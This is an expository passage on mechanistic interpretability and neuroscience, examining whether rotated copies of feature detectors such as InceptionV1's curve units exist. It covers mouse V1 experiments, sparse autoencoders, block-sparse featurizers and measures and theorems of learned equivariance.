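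In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) report that some cells in mouse V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, resemble these detectors. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs, rather than drawings of fine and coarse texture, while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image, then used the networks to generate new images for individual neurons. On the second day, they showed these images to the same neurons to test the predictions. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, after allowing for noise in the recordings.

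For each neuron, they generated the single most exciting image and then a set of 20 varied ones, adapting the method of Cadena and colleagues. The procedure minimises

L = (1/20)·Σ_i max(0.85 − r_i/r_best, 0) − λ·min d(I_i, I_j).

Here r_i is the predicted response to image I_i, r_best is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and d is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. The first term penalises any image whose predicted response falls below 85% of r_best. The second, weighted by λ, favours a larger distance between the two most similar images. The features that all 20 images share are probably necessary for a strong response, and the features that vary can change without weakening it much. In the animals, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the most exciting image, somewhat less than the model predicted.

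For many neurons, the images had two parts. One part stayed almost the same in all 20, while the other looked like different pieces cut from a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this "bipartite invariance". To test it, they built images that placed a fixed patch from the best image beside a random crop of an optimised texture. Real neurons responded to these at 86% of the level for the unconstrained varied images. Images made entirely from texture crops reached only 31%, so the fixed part is not just more texture. Both parts contribute, since blanking the fixed part of the best image lowered the response to 74% and blanking the variable part lowered it to 33%.

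The link with high-low units is spatial frequency. The variable part had finer texture than the fixed part in about 77% of neurons, and coarser texture in only about 5%. The formula above doesn't require this difference. The modelling procedure doesn't seem to create it either, since simulated classic simple and complex cells showed only marginal differences when put through the same steps. In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, contrasts these neurons with the classic cells, which respond to edges defined by brightness.

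Another test used photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked. Ding and colleagues replaced each bird and its background with gratings that either matched or differed in frequency, orientation or both. Of 1,200 randomly selected neurons, 99.1% responded most to an image with a difference across the outline. Three of the four image sets contained such a difference, so chance alone could produce up to 75%, but most of the simulated classic cells preferred a single uniform grating. The difference was in frequency alone for 39.2% of the neurons, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. The 21.6% do not fit the definition of a high-low unit, which requires a change of frequency. The researchers also ran this test only in the predictive model and did not check the result in the animals.

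The mouse cells are also more selective about texture than InceptionV1's high-low units, which respond to many kinds of fine and coarse texture. When Ding and colleagues replaced a neuron's fixed patch with pieces of random photographs, its response fell to 55%, and substituting another neuron's preferred texture lowered it to 74%. It is also unclear whether high-low units tolerate shifts more on the fine side than on the coarse side, a difference central to the description of the mouse cells. Applying the same two-part method to the fifteen units in mixed3a would answer this and be much easier than the experiment with mice.

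Whether the discovery fulfils the 2020 prediction depends partly on how specific the prediction was. It named a type of detector but no species, brain area or proportion of cells. The images came from an optimisation that did not use the earlier work, which counts in the prediction's favour, but the interpretation was less independent. Olah and colleagues thank Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the study by Ding and colleagues, for discussing connections with neuroscience. The abstract of *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), a preprint of the same study, suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The abstract of the published article omits this claim. The article's discussion makes a weaker one that fits the evidence better, saying only that the two kinds of system may share the feature for detecting boundaries.

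There is even less evidence of a shared circuit. Ding and colleagues combined their models with a map of synapses in mouse V1 and found that neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that sent them input. Their diversity index increased by an average of 0.16 between connected neurons and 0.14 between nearby neurons without a synapse, but the comparison included only 19 sending neurons. These results do not show whether a two-part cell gets its orientation from fine-texture and coarse-texture inputs on opposite sides, as a high-low unit does. Ding and colleagues expect more complete maps to show how several inputs together shape one such cell.

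The results also don't establish a family. The main text describes individual neurons and the proportions with each preference, but doesn't give the distribution of orientations for the border between the two parts. The researchers could get this from the existing data by drawing an arrow from the centre of each neuron's fixed part to the centre of its variable part. Plotting the angles of these arrows for the 1,200 neurons would show whether any directions are missing. Even a full circle of angles would not show that the neurons are copies of one another, since their preferred textures differ. To test that, the researchers could rotate the images that excite one neuron, use the model to predict which other neurons should respond, and show the rotated images to the mice. They would also have to move each image to the right place in the animal's field of view, because a neuron in the cortex,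 unlike a convolutional unit, covers only one small region.

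## Missing, uneven and mixed copies

The ten curve units of mixed3b are the most thoroughly tested family in InceptionV1, but they don't cover the circle evenly. Their radial tuning plot, which draws each unit's responses as a petal pointing towards its preferred orientation, has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The 2020 paper that published this plot also states that the ten units together span all orientations. Both can be right, because the size of a gap depends on the arcs the experimenter draws to test the units.

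Each unit responds to tight arcs over a wider range of angles than to flat ones. If two neighbouring units in the earlier made-up example (arcs 120 pixels long, a tolerance of 15 degrees) were 60 degrees apart, their ranges would have no gap between them for arcs with a radius of 60 pixels. The gap would be about 1 degree for a radius of 240 pixels and about 23 degrees for a radius of 960 pixels.

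A gap can mean that a member is missing or that the members are unevenly spaced. Ten units could occupy ten of twelve places set 30 degrees apart, leaving two gaps of 60 degrees. With Gaussian tuning curves of standard deviation 18 degrees, the family's summed response would then drop from 1.51 to 0.51 in the middle of each gap. Alternatively, the ten units may crowd together at some angles. The smaller gaps at the bottom of the plot suggest that the spacing is at least somewhat uneven. A list of the ten preferred orientations would show which explanation is right, but the researchers published plots instead.

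### Units that respond to two curves

Mixed3b has other curve units besides the ten, which partly explains the gaps. These double curve detectors, such as unit 359, each respond to curves at two very different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

A double curve unit has two bumps in its tuning curve, while the other units have one, so it does not fit the prediction that all the tuning curves have the same shape. It also differs from the early curve units with echoes, because no resemblance between the two curves explains why it responds to both.

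These units also cast some doubt on how pure the main family is. Researchers sorted whole units into families by inspection and put those with a second preferred curve in a separate category, which makes the main family look purer.

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Suppose a curve bulging left activates units 359 and X by 1 each, and a curve bulging right activates units 359 and Y by 1 each. Unit 359 responds equally to both curves, but a later unit that adds the activations of 359 and X and subtracts that of Y gets 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 from the left curve and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 from the right one.

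In this arrangement, if X also responds to something else, X alone will sometimes send 1 to the later unit when there is no curve. The network can tolerate such errors if they are rare, and the arrangement lets it represent a curve at an angle for which it has no dedicated unit. A missing unit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the layer can't detect curves at that angle.

### Small differences between copies

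The units with a single bump are not exact copies either. Their heatmaps for drawn curves contain narrow streaks, where a barely perceptible change in orientation or curvature alters the response by several standard deviations. The researchers conclude that curve units are fragile, and they report the same problem in other families, as early as the Gabor units of conv2d1.

The pixel grid may cause some of the streaks. When an arc turns by one degree, a point 60 pixels from the centre moves about one pixel, and InceptionV1's first layer applies its filters every two pixels. A small turn can therefore change how the arc lines up with the filter positions. Comparing two units a quarter-turn apart would help test this. A quarter-turn maps the grid onto itself, so if the grid causes the streaks and the weights are true copies, the second unit should have roughly the same streaks, shifted by 90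 degrees. If it doesn't, the weights probably differ.

Some of the irregularity starts in the messy Gabor filters of conv2d0. These filters may be messy because little of the training signal reached the early layers, since InceptionV1 predates the adoption of batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which both make deep networks easier to train. The curve units look much more regular than the filters they depend on, so the layers in between must average out much of the mess or compensate for it.

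Connections can be irregular too, such as the one from conv2d2 unit 181 to mixed3a unit 70 in the high-low frequency family. The researchers who described these families warn that a unit may be wired slightly differently from the others in its family. This makes studying one member a less reliable way to understand the rest, because a difference in wiring could affect later layers without being visible on a tuning plot.

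### Looking for directions instead of units

In 2024, Gorton returned to the same five layers to look for features spread over several units. A sparse autoencoder approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x)·d_i.

Here b is a constant, each d_i is a direction (a fixed mixture of units), and f_i(x) is the non-negative strength of feature i. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a sparsity penalty, also called an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the strengths. A larger λ favours descriptions with fewer or weaker features.

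Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image, favouring those with large activations to avoid wasting computing time on blank backgrounds. Each autoencoder processed 5 billion activations during training. The autoencoders had twice as many features as there were units in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b.

From mixed3a onwards, InceptionV1 divides each layer into branches with different filter sizes. Gorton used only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. But in a later experiment on the whole of mixed3b, no feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch, and even the most concentrated one had only about 80% of its positive weights there. Curves were among the most concentrated features, so the choice of branch probably harmed them less than most.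 An autoencoder trained on one branch can still miss features that depend on several.

Gorton then tested the curve features with drawn arcs like those used in the 2020 study. Some features closely matched the known units. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at angles that no known unit covered. Gorton plots only a subset of the new features and gives no count, so it is unclear whether they fill every gap. She describes the paper as a very early report that relies on examples and does not defend the general trend systematically.

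The result for unit 359 is easier to interpret. The three features with the largest weights on it were two single curves at different orientations and a double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curves rose.

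This trend is informative because a larger penalty doesn't always favour splitting. In the example with units X and Y, the left curve activates 359 and X by 1 each. If all directions have length 1, describing the curve with separate features for 359 and X takes a total strength of 2. A single direction that mixes the two units equally takes only √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty favours a feature for the left curve alone. But suppose the two curves nearly always appeared together, as the two sides of one shape. Together they would activate 359 by 2 and X and Y by 1 each. One joint direction could describe this with a strength of √6, or about 2.45, while two single-curve features would take 2.83, so the penalty would favour a double curve feature.

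Gorton's trend suggests that the two curves mostly occur separately and that the layer as a whole can distinguish them. The trend comes from one unit and three autoencoders, and it does not show whether later layers use the two curves separately.

### What the autoencoder may add

Based on Gorton's evidence, the curve family looks incomplete if we count individual units, but complete or nearly complete if we count directions in activation space. A sceptic could object that a sparse autoencoder might spread features across all orientations regardless of what the network had stored.

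Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give this worry some support. They trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle, which has no special angles. The autoencoders divided the circle into arcs, with different features active on different arcs. The total loss kept falling slightly as the autoencoders gained features, and levelled off only after dozens. A ring of separate features can therefore come from data with no separate parts, and the number of features can reflect the size of the autoencoder.

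But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, which represents the feature's intensity, the autoencoders stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each end of an axis, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider varying intensity more realistic, and it fits photographs, where curves range from faint to sharp. If mixed3b stored curves as a flat circle with varying intensity, Gorton's autoencoder should have found about four broad features. It found more features, and they were narrower, so a flat circle is probably too simple a model of how the layer stores curves.

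Michaud and colleagues also examined an autoencoder with 7,680 features, trained on mixed3b. If many features share one continuous set, neighbouring features should point in nearly the same direction. A meaningful fraction of the features had a neighbour very close in direction. However, the L1 penalty does little to discourage an autoencoder from learning the same feature twice, so some of these pairs may be duplicates.

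There is a limit to what the method can invent. In Gorton's autoencoders, a feature's strength is a weighted sum of the units' activations plus a constant, set to zero if the total is negative. Take two neighbouring units 60 degrees apart, with tuning curves of standard deviation 18 degrees. At the first unit's preferred angle, the pair responds with about 1.00 and 0.00, and halfway between the two preferred angles with 0.25 and 0.25. The sum is 1.00 at either peak but only 0.50 in the gap, where the new feature should be strongest. Subtracting both responses from a constant would reverse this order, but the feature would then respond most strongly when there was no curve at all. No other weights avoid the problem. With tuning curves this narrow, a feature that peaks in the gap has to draw on other units that respond there, such as the double curve units. (If the standard deviation were above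 about 27 degrees, the two neighbours would be enough.)

The new features are decent evidence that mixed3b holds information about curves in the gaps, but poor evidence of how many copies there are or how they are spaced. They also don't show how strongly the layer responds in the gaps, because Gorton plots responses in standard deviations, so a weak feature can look as strong as any other.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested how an autoencoder's settings affect the features it learns, using synthetic data made by mixing known curved shapes in a 128-dimensional space. The autoencoders had 512 features. When they could use about four at a time, a small fixed group tended to cover each shape jointly, like a set of coordinate axes. When they could use many more, redundant features with partly overlapping ranges became dominant, a pattern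 the paper calls dilution. According to Goodfire's plain-language companion to the study, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, dilution also occurs in autoencoders trained on real networks, where features cover regions of different sizes and locations. This variation counts against the idea that the method imposes even spacing, though Goodfire's examples come from a language model.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that a continuous set allows many equally good arrangements of features, so different training runs can produce different ones. This suggests a test for the curve family. If mixed3b stores separate curve features at particular angles, autoencoders trained from different random starts should find features at the same angles. If it stores a continuous set, the angles should differ between runs, and larger autoencoders may find more features.

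### One continuous set of curves

A feature manifold is a smooth set of activations that represents every version of a feature, such as a curve at every angle. In 2024, Gorton mentioned evidence that the curve features form one. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue that the curve units and Gorton's features are fragments of a single curve manifold in InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2020 curve study, is a co-author of the 2026 paper.

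Fel and colleagues use a block-sparse featurizer, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but groups its directions into blocks. For each input, it keeps the few blocks with the largest overall activity and sets the rest to zero. Within an active block, every coordinate can be positive or negative. The overall size of the coordinates gives the strength of the pattern, and their proportions give its version, here the angle of the curve. One block can represent every angle, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs a new feature for each range of angles.

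They gave each block 16 dimensions and showed the network drawn curves at every angle. One block stayed active throughout. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's output m(θ) traced a closed loop, which Fel and colleagues split into Fourier harmonics:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω [A_ω·cos(ωθ) + B_ω·sin(ωθ)].

Here θ is the angle of the drawn curve, m₀ is the average output, and A_ω and B_ω are fixed lists of numbers. As the drawn curve turns once, harmonic ω goes around in its own plane ω times. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first has a different value at every angle. The second repeats after 180 degrees, so it encodes the line a curve lies along but not which way the curve bulges. The third repeats after 120 degrees. Three harmonics take up six dimensions, which fits the earlier evidence that a flat circle is too simple a description.

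A family of separate units would produce a similar spectrum, so the harmonics do not rule one out. If every unit has the same Gaussian tuning curve, with a standard deviation of σ radians, the share of the variance in harmonic ω is proportional to exp(−σ²ω²). When σ is equivalent to 25 degrees, the first three shares are 54%, 31% and 12%. Fel and colleagues report that their measured shares are far from random, but the more relevant comparison is with a set of identical copies.

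They also propose that curve families that repeat after 180 degrees take their signal from the second harmonic. The earlier observation they cite is about families such as lines, whose own symmetry already explains the 180-degree period.

The shares also don't measure spacing, because the formula above holds wherever the units' preferred angles lie. The shape of each loop gives more information about it. Ten identical, evenly spaced units would make the first three loops exact circles, while gaps would usually flatten them into ellipses. If the family had twelve places but lacked the units at 60 and 120 degrees, the first loop would be about 11% longer in one direction than in the other. The roundness of the real loops would therefore be a measure of unevenness that does not depend on how an autoencoder divides up the circle.

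Evidence for block-sparse methods in general comes from other data. On a synthetic mixture of curved shapes, the three versions that Fel and colleagues tested recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance in each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. This result is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because they generated the mixture from the same assumption that they built into the method. They also found that blocks described activations more compactly than single directions did, but this was in DINOv3, a much newer vision model.

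The manifold account and the family account are compatible. As a curve turns, the activations of ten broadly tuned units trace a continuous loop, and each unit measures the loop along one axis. But in the manifold account, a gap is a stretch of the loop that lies far from every unit's axis, and the number of copies is the number of axes, not the number of kinds of curve the network can represent.

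### Finding families automatically

People assembled most of these families by inspecting units one at a time. An automatic method could find members they missed, such as features spread over several units, and would depend less on their expectations.

*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* describes an early attempt. The researchers applied independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources of variation, to activations from a million photographs. They also tested the method on 28 artificial Gabor filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase. It recovered all three properties, while principal component analysis, a more common technique, missed the angle. In conv2d0 and conv2d1, the method found every property the researchers expected, including the angle of the Gabor filters. But a person still had to interpret the images generated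 for each component, and the researchers acknowledge the danger of confirmation bias. The method also shows only that angle matters in a layer, not which units are copies of one another.

Gorton made the search for copies part of the training with the group crosscoder. Each of its features has a block of numbers for each of the 32 rotated and reflected versions of a photograph. The crosscoder works on one position at a time and predicts the activations at the corresponding position in every version. Gorton sampled only positions inside a circle to avoid effects at the edges of the rotated images.

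Rotating a feature then means shifting its blocks around the circle without changing the numbers inside them. In a simplified version with four quarter-turns, a feature for a curve at 0 degrees has blocks for the layer's responses to curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A feature for a curve at 90 degrees has the same blocks in the order 90, 180, 270, 0. Shifting them by one place makes the two features equal. Gorton defines the similarity of features i and j as their best match under any of the 32 transformations:

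S_ij = max_g cos(f_i, g·f_j).

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Gorton used these similarities to draw a two-dimensional map that places similar features close together. The features formed clusters that largely corresponded to the families people had described. A cluster of corners and divots ran from angular shapes to rounded ones. The families were less distinct in a map of features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but the similarity measure for that map did not account for rotation. It therefore kept rotated copies apart, while S_ij brings them together by definition. In an appendix, Gorton describes a way to rotate the features of an ordinary autoencoder too. A map made that way would be a fairer comparison, but the paper includes no results from this method.

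The crosscoder also recovered the different periods of curves and lines without labels for either. But a high similarity between two features doesn't mean that the network's copies are equally strong at every angle. In the four-block example, both features contain the layer's responses to the same four curves in a different order. If mixed3b responded weakly to curves at 90 degrees, that block would be weak in both features, and they would still match perfectly after the shift. The method groups features by the patterns they respond to, whether or not the layer represents every angle equally. A weakly represented angle should have a small block, so plotting block size against angle for each cluster would extend the search for gaps from the curve units to every family in mixed3b.

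## How symmetric whole layers and networks are

The ten curve units make up about 2% of mixed3b's 480 units. Researchers chose these and the other well-studied families because their units looked like copies of one another, so even perfect copying within them would reveal little about the rest of the network. Several groups have measured whole layers rather than selected units. Their measures differ in how they allow a layer's responses to change when the image rotates, which explains some of the disagreement between their results.

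### Predicting the features of a rotated image

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked whether one fixed linear map could turn a layer's responses to any image into its responses to the transformed image. If φ(x) lists the responses to image x, and g is a quarter-turn, they looked for a matrix A and a constant b such that

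φ(gx) ≈ Aφ(x) + b

for every x. If the layer consisted entirely of exact copies, A would have a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. Many other matrices also satisfy the equation, so this test is more lenient than a test for copying.

They applied it to the five convolutional layers of AlexNet. In one version, they fed transformed photographs to the lower layers, used a linear map to undo the transformation, and passed the result to the upper layers. They adjusted the map to make the final classifications as accurate as possible. AlexNet's top guess is wrong for 43% of ordinary photographs, so an error near 43% means that the map removed nearly all the error the transformation had added. They also counted the channels (called units here) that the map could avoid mixing with others while losing little accuracy.

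| Layer where the map acts | Error, left-right flip | Error, vertical flip | Error, quarter-turn | Channels invariant to left-right flip | Channels invariant to quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no map | 44% | 75% | 75% | – | – |
| Conv1 | 43% | 43% | 44% | 54% | 44% |
| Conv2 | 45% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 11% |
| Conv3 | 45% | 46% | 47% | 62% | 31% |
| Conv4 | 44% | 48% | 49% | 89% | 26% |
| Conv5 | 44% | 51% | 53% | almost 100% | 22% |

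Quarter-turns are harder to undo in deeper layers, which agrees with the finding that InceptionV1's rotated families become rarer in its middle layers. But even at Conv5, the map removes 22 of the 32 percentage points of extra error, more than one would expect if the deeper layers could handle rotation only through families of copies.

A linear map can relate a layer's responses before and after a rotation even if the layer has no rotated copies of its filters. For example, a layer might have simple edge filters at 0 and 45 degrees, each measuring how quickly brightness changes in its direction. It has no filter at 90 degrees, but it can compute that response exactly, as √2 times the 45-degree response minus the 0-degree response. It can compute the 135-degree response similarly. The layer therefore passes the linear test for quarter-turns, although neither filter is a quarter-turned copy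 of the other. This works only with signed responses. Lenc and Vedaldi measured AlexNet before each ReLU, where responses are still signed, and found the maps harder to learn after it.

Their other results also suggest mixing. When they limited how many inputs could contribute to each predicted response, the best limit for vertical flips in the early layers was 25, while an exact exchange would need only one. Some of these inputs may only correct for small misalignments between positions. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) lists difficulty of interpretation as a drawback of this method, and here it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from copies.

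The results for left-right flips fit less well with InceptionV1's mirrored pairs. In AlexNet's Conv4, 89% of the channels are approximately invariant on their own, which leaves at most 11% for pairs that exchange responses. InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dogs through three layers. AlexNet may have fewer such pairs, or confusing the two members of a pair may hardly affect its classifications. The invariance count can't distinguish between these explanations because it depends on accuracy.

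### Sensitivity to very small rotations

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured what happens when an image barely moves. They rotate the image by a tiny angle t, run the network, and rotate any feature map back by the same angle. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the result changes:

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ₂(t)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(t)x)] at t = 0.

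Here ρ₁(t) rotates the image and ρ₂(t) rotates the output. Class scores have no spatial layout, so ρ₂ leaves them unchanged. The local equivariance error, or LEE, is the squared length of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images. For example, if rotating an image changes a classifier's two scores at rates of 0.3 and −0.1 per degree, the error for that image is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05.

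For a curve unit at the centre of the image, the Lie derivative is the slope of its tuning curve. With the standard deviation of 45 degrees used in the earlier four-unit example, the slope is zero at the peak and about 0.013 per degree at 45 degrees away. The family's error is therefore positive, even though a quarter-turn exchanges its responses exactly. This is because ρ₂ rotates each map in place and never moves a response from one unit to another. LEE therefore can't be used to test for families within a layer, though it is a sound measure of the final class scores.

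The Lie derivative does help to locate where equivariance breaks down. If f follows h, the chain rule gives

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df·(Lh)(x),

so the total error consists of the new error from f and the error from h as f transmits it. In convolutional networks, Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to downsampling and to non-linear steps such as the ReLU. The breakdown by layer was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of size.

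They attribute this to aliasing, in which a fine pattern sampled on too coarse a grid appears as a false, coarser pattern. For example, a row of 16 samples can represent a wave with six cycles. If a layer keeps every other sample, the remaining eight look like a wave with two cycles, which moves left when the image moves right. A ReLU can also cause aliasing, because it creates sharp corners that contain finer detail than the grid can represent. Aliasing is therefore a plausible cause of the streaks in the curve units' heatmaps.

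A classifier with a low LEE can still perform very poorly on images rotated by 90 degrees, because LEE measures only how its output changes under very small rotations.

### Measures that let units exchange responses

Motyka (2022), in *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined two scores that separate invariance within a unit from the exchange of responses between units. Channel equivariance compares a unit's map for the rotated image with a rotated copy of its map for the original image. Layer equivariance compares the unit's map for the rotated image with the rotated original maps of every unit in the layer and keeps the best match. A family of rotated copies should therefore score highly on layer equivariance even if each member scores poorly on channel equivariance.

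Motyka compared maps by correlation instead of the more common cosine similarity, because a shared background level inflates the cosine. The maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0. Adding 1 to every entry raises it to 0.86, although the patterns still don't match, while the correlation stays at −0.33. In a 44-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine scores for quarter-turns had a correlation of 0.63 with the average size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for the correlation-based scores.

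Layer equivariance still has weaknesses as a test for families. Several units may have the same partner, so a high score doesn't require a permutation. Good matches are also more likely to occur by chance in wider layers, so a fair comparison between networks would need a baseline from untrained networks of the same width.

In October 2026, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, proposed a test that doesn't search for partners at all. For a set of images, they take the dot product of a layer's responses to each pair of images and collect the results in a table K. They do the same for the rotated images to get K′. After centring both tables, they compute

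CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖·‖K′‖),

where CKA stands for centred kernel alignment. Reordering a layer's units leaves every dot product unchanged, so a layer made entirely of exact copies scores 1. On networks with built-in rotation, the CKA error correctly fell to zero at the angles each network was designed for. LEE did not detect the equivariance of any of them, even one built for all angles.

If the hidden transformation preserves distances, as a permutation does, a score below 1 rules out exact equivariance, but a score of 1 doesn't prove that copies exist. Schlesinger and colleagues illustrate this with a related measure, the share of information common to a filter's responses to an image and to its rotated version. They ran all 65,536 possible 4×4 black-and-white images through a filter for left-right changes in brightness. The share was 1 for a half-turn, which only reverses the sign of the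 response, and about 0.20 for a quarter-turn. So a single filter can pass the test for half-turns without a copy, but would need a second filter to pass for quarter-turns.

### What raises learned equivariance

Training on transformed images is the most obvious cause. Schlesinger and colleagues trained convolutional networks, vision transformers and other designs on tasks such as recognising small photographs and predicting fluid flow, with ten runs for each combination of design and task. Rotating the training examples raised the final layer's CKA score on most tasks, but not on colourising photographs. The experiments were small, and InceptionV1's curve and edge families are not in the final layer.

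Motyka found that random crops and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, increased equivariance to shifts, while some other augmentations had no clear effect. Gruver and colleagues also found that a training recipe with CutMix substantially lowered the shift error of one network. This is surprising because CutMix doesn't require the network to treat shifted images alike.

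The results on size appear to conflict. Motyka found that smaller models learned more shift-equivariant features. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) likewise reported in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* that lower capacity, augmentation and convolution raise learned equivariance. But when Gruver and colleagues compared 410 ImageNet classifiers, the larger and more accurate ones tended to have lower equivariance errors for shifts, rotations and shears. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers.

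Both could be right, because Motyka's scores compare feature maps inside a network, while Gruver's comparison concerns the final output. A large network can reach stable answers by combining many features that are not individually equivariant, whereas a small one may have to reuse the same feature everywhere. Neither study tested this explanation. Motyka found that, across well-known classifiers, higher accuracy was associated mainly with equivariance in the final layer, so accuracy alone may not indicate how many copies the early layers contain.

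Findings also conflict on whether training objectives can increase equivariance. Motyka reports that rewarding equivariance directly did not make features in the early and middle layers more equivariant. Bökman and Kahl penalised a VGG11 for responding differently to mirror images and found almost exact mirrored pairs of filters in its first layer. They examined only mirror symmetry, which photographs already largely have, and this may have made the task easier.

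Learned equivariance also weakens on unfamiliar images. Gruver and colleagues found larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and even larger ones on medical images. So a family measured on ImageNet photographs might be less regular on X-rays or microscope slides.

### Orientation bias follows the training images

The orientations in the training images can also affect how a network spaces its units. Vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in photographs. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, a system with limited resources should devote more of them to common inputs.

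Suppose ten line detectors start as identical copies, 18 degrees apart. If edges near vertical are 1.5 times as common as average, then under the hypothesis the units there should be 1.5 times as dense, or 12 degrees apart, with tuning curves two-thirds as wide. The same number of units still responds at every angle, but they are no longer exact rotated copies, because their tuning curves differ in width and are unevenly spaced.

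The benefit is finer discrimination, which Henderson and Serences measured with Fisher information:

FI(θ) = Σ_i f_i′(θ)² / v_i(θ).

Here f_i′ is the slope of unit i's tuning curve and v_i is the variance of its responses to different images with the same orientation. In the example, tuning curves are 1.5 times as steep near the vertical orientation, so if the variance stays the same, Fisher information there is 1.5² = 2.25 times as large. The theory they tested therefore predicts that Fisher information should be proportional to the square of how common an orientation is.

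To test whether training images cause the bias, they trained twelve VGG-16 networks on ImageNet. Four were trained on upright photographs, four on photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees, and four on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. They faded each photograph into a grey surround so that its straight borders would not add vertical and horizontal lines. They also left out random flips, which would have altered the mix of orientations.

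The bias rotated with the photographs. In a deep layer, the most common preferred orientations and most of the narrowest tuning curves moved 22.5 or 45 degrees away from vertical and horizontal. The pixel grid was the same in all twelve networks, so it can't be the main cause of the bias. In the upright networks, the bias appeared within the first 50,000 of 400,000 training steps, before accuracy levelled off.

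The results differed from the theory in detail. Fisher information peaked about 5 degrees to either side of the most common orientations and dipped at those orientations. Many narrowly tuned units peaked exactly there, and a tuning curve is flat at its peak. Henderson and Serences suggest that the network may be better suited to detecting common orientations than to measuring them precisely.

These findings limit how far one can generalise from InceptionV1's tidier families. Training made VGG-16's middle and deep layers less evenly sensitive across orientations. In untrained networks, Fisher information was nearly flat across orientations even though the random filters were not copies of one another, so equal sensitivity to all angles is poor evidence of copying.

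The same experiment could help explain the gaps in mixed3b's curve family. If photographs cause the gaps, training InceptionV1 on photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees should rotate the gaps by the same amount. If the pixel grid causes them, they should stay where they are. If they are accidents, they should differ from one training run to the next.

### Must a symmetric network have symmetric layers?

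Mathematicians have studied whether a network that is exactly equivariant from input to output must also be equivariant at every layer.

Bökman and Kahl show that a network can be invariant even if its earlier filters are asymmetric. If the last layer has only zero weights, the output is always zero, whatever the earlier filters are. Setting those unused filters to zero as well makes the layers symmetric without changing the output. They also prove that a two-layer ReLU network whose weight matrices are both invertible can be equivariant only if its hidden layer is. Invertibility is a strong condition, since it requires as many hidden units as inputs.

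Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved a version for deep networks in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. The result requires identifiable weights, meaning that any other weights computing the same function differ only by a harmless change to the hidden units, such as renumbering them. This condition may hold after removing inactive or duplicate units.

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for a fully connected classifier that always gives an image and its mirror image the same scores. Flipping every first-layer filter left to right makes the network give each image the scores it used to give the mirror image. Those scores were the same, so the network's function has not changed. By identifiability, the flipped filters must be the old filters in a different order. Each filter therefore either is symmetric or has a mirrored copy, and the next layer's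 weights must be reordered to match. The argument then continues through the later layers.

Whether the condition holds depends on the non-linear step. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for some functions, including tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, but not for deep ReLU networks in general. One obstacle is the identity

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z,

which lets two filters with opposite weights carry a signed number through a layer unchanged. If two such pairs carry the numbers a and b, another network could carry a + b and a − b instead and recover a and b in the next layer. The two networks compute the same function, but no renumbering or rescaling turns one into the other.

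Shahverdi and colleagues saw this effect in small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for treating mirror images differently. With tanh, the 64 first-layer filters were mostly symmetric or had mirrored counterparts, some with reversed signs. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that obeys the same identity, a network trained to reproduce its input had many filters paired with their negatives. InceptionV1's conv2d0 also contains many opposite-sign pairs, so the obstacle may matter in practice. Work on the ReLU case continues. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) addresses the shallowest networks and *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) addresses slightly deeper ones, but InceptionV1 has more than twenty layers.

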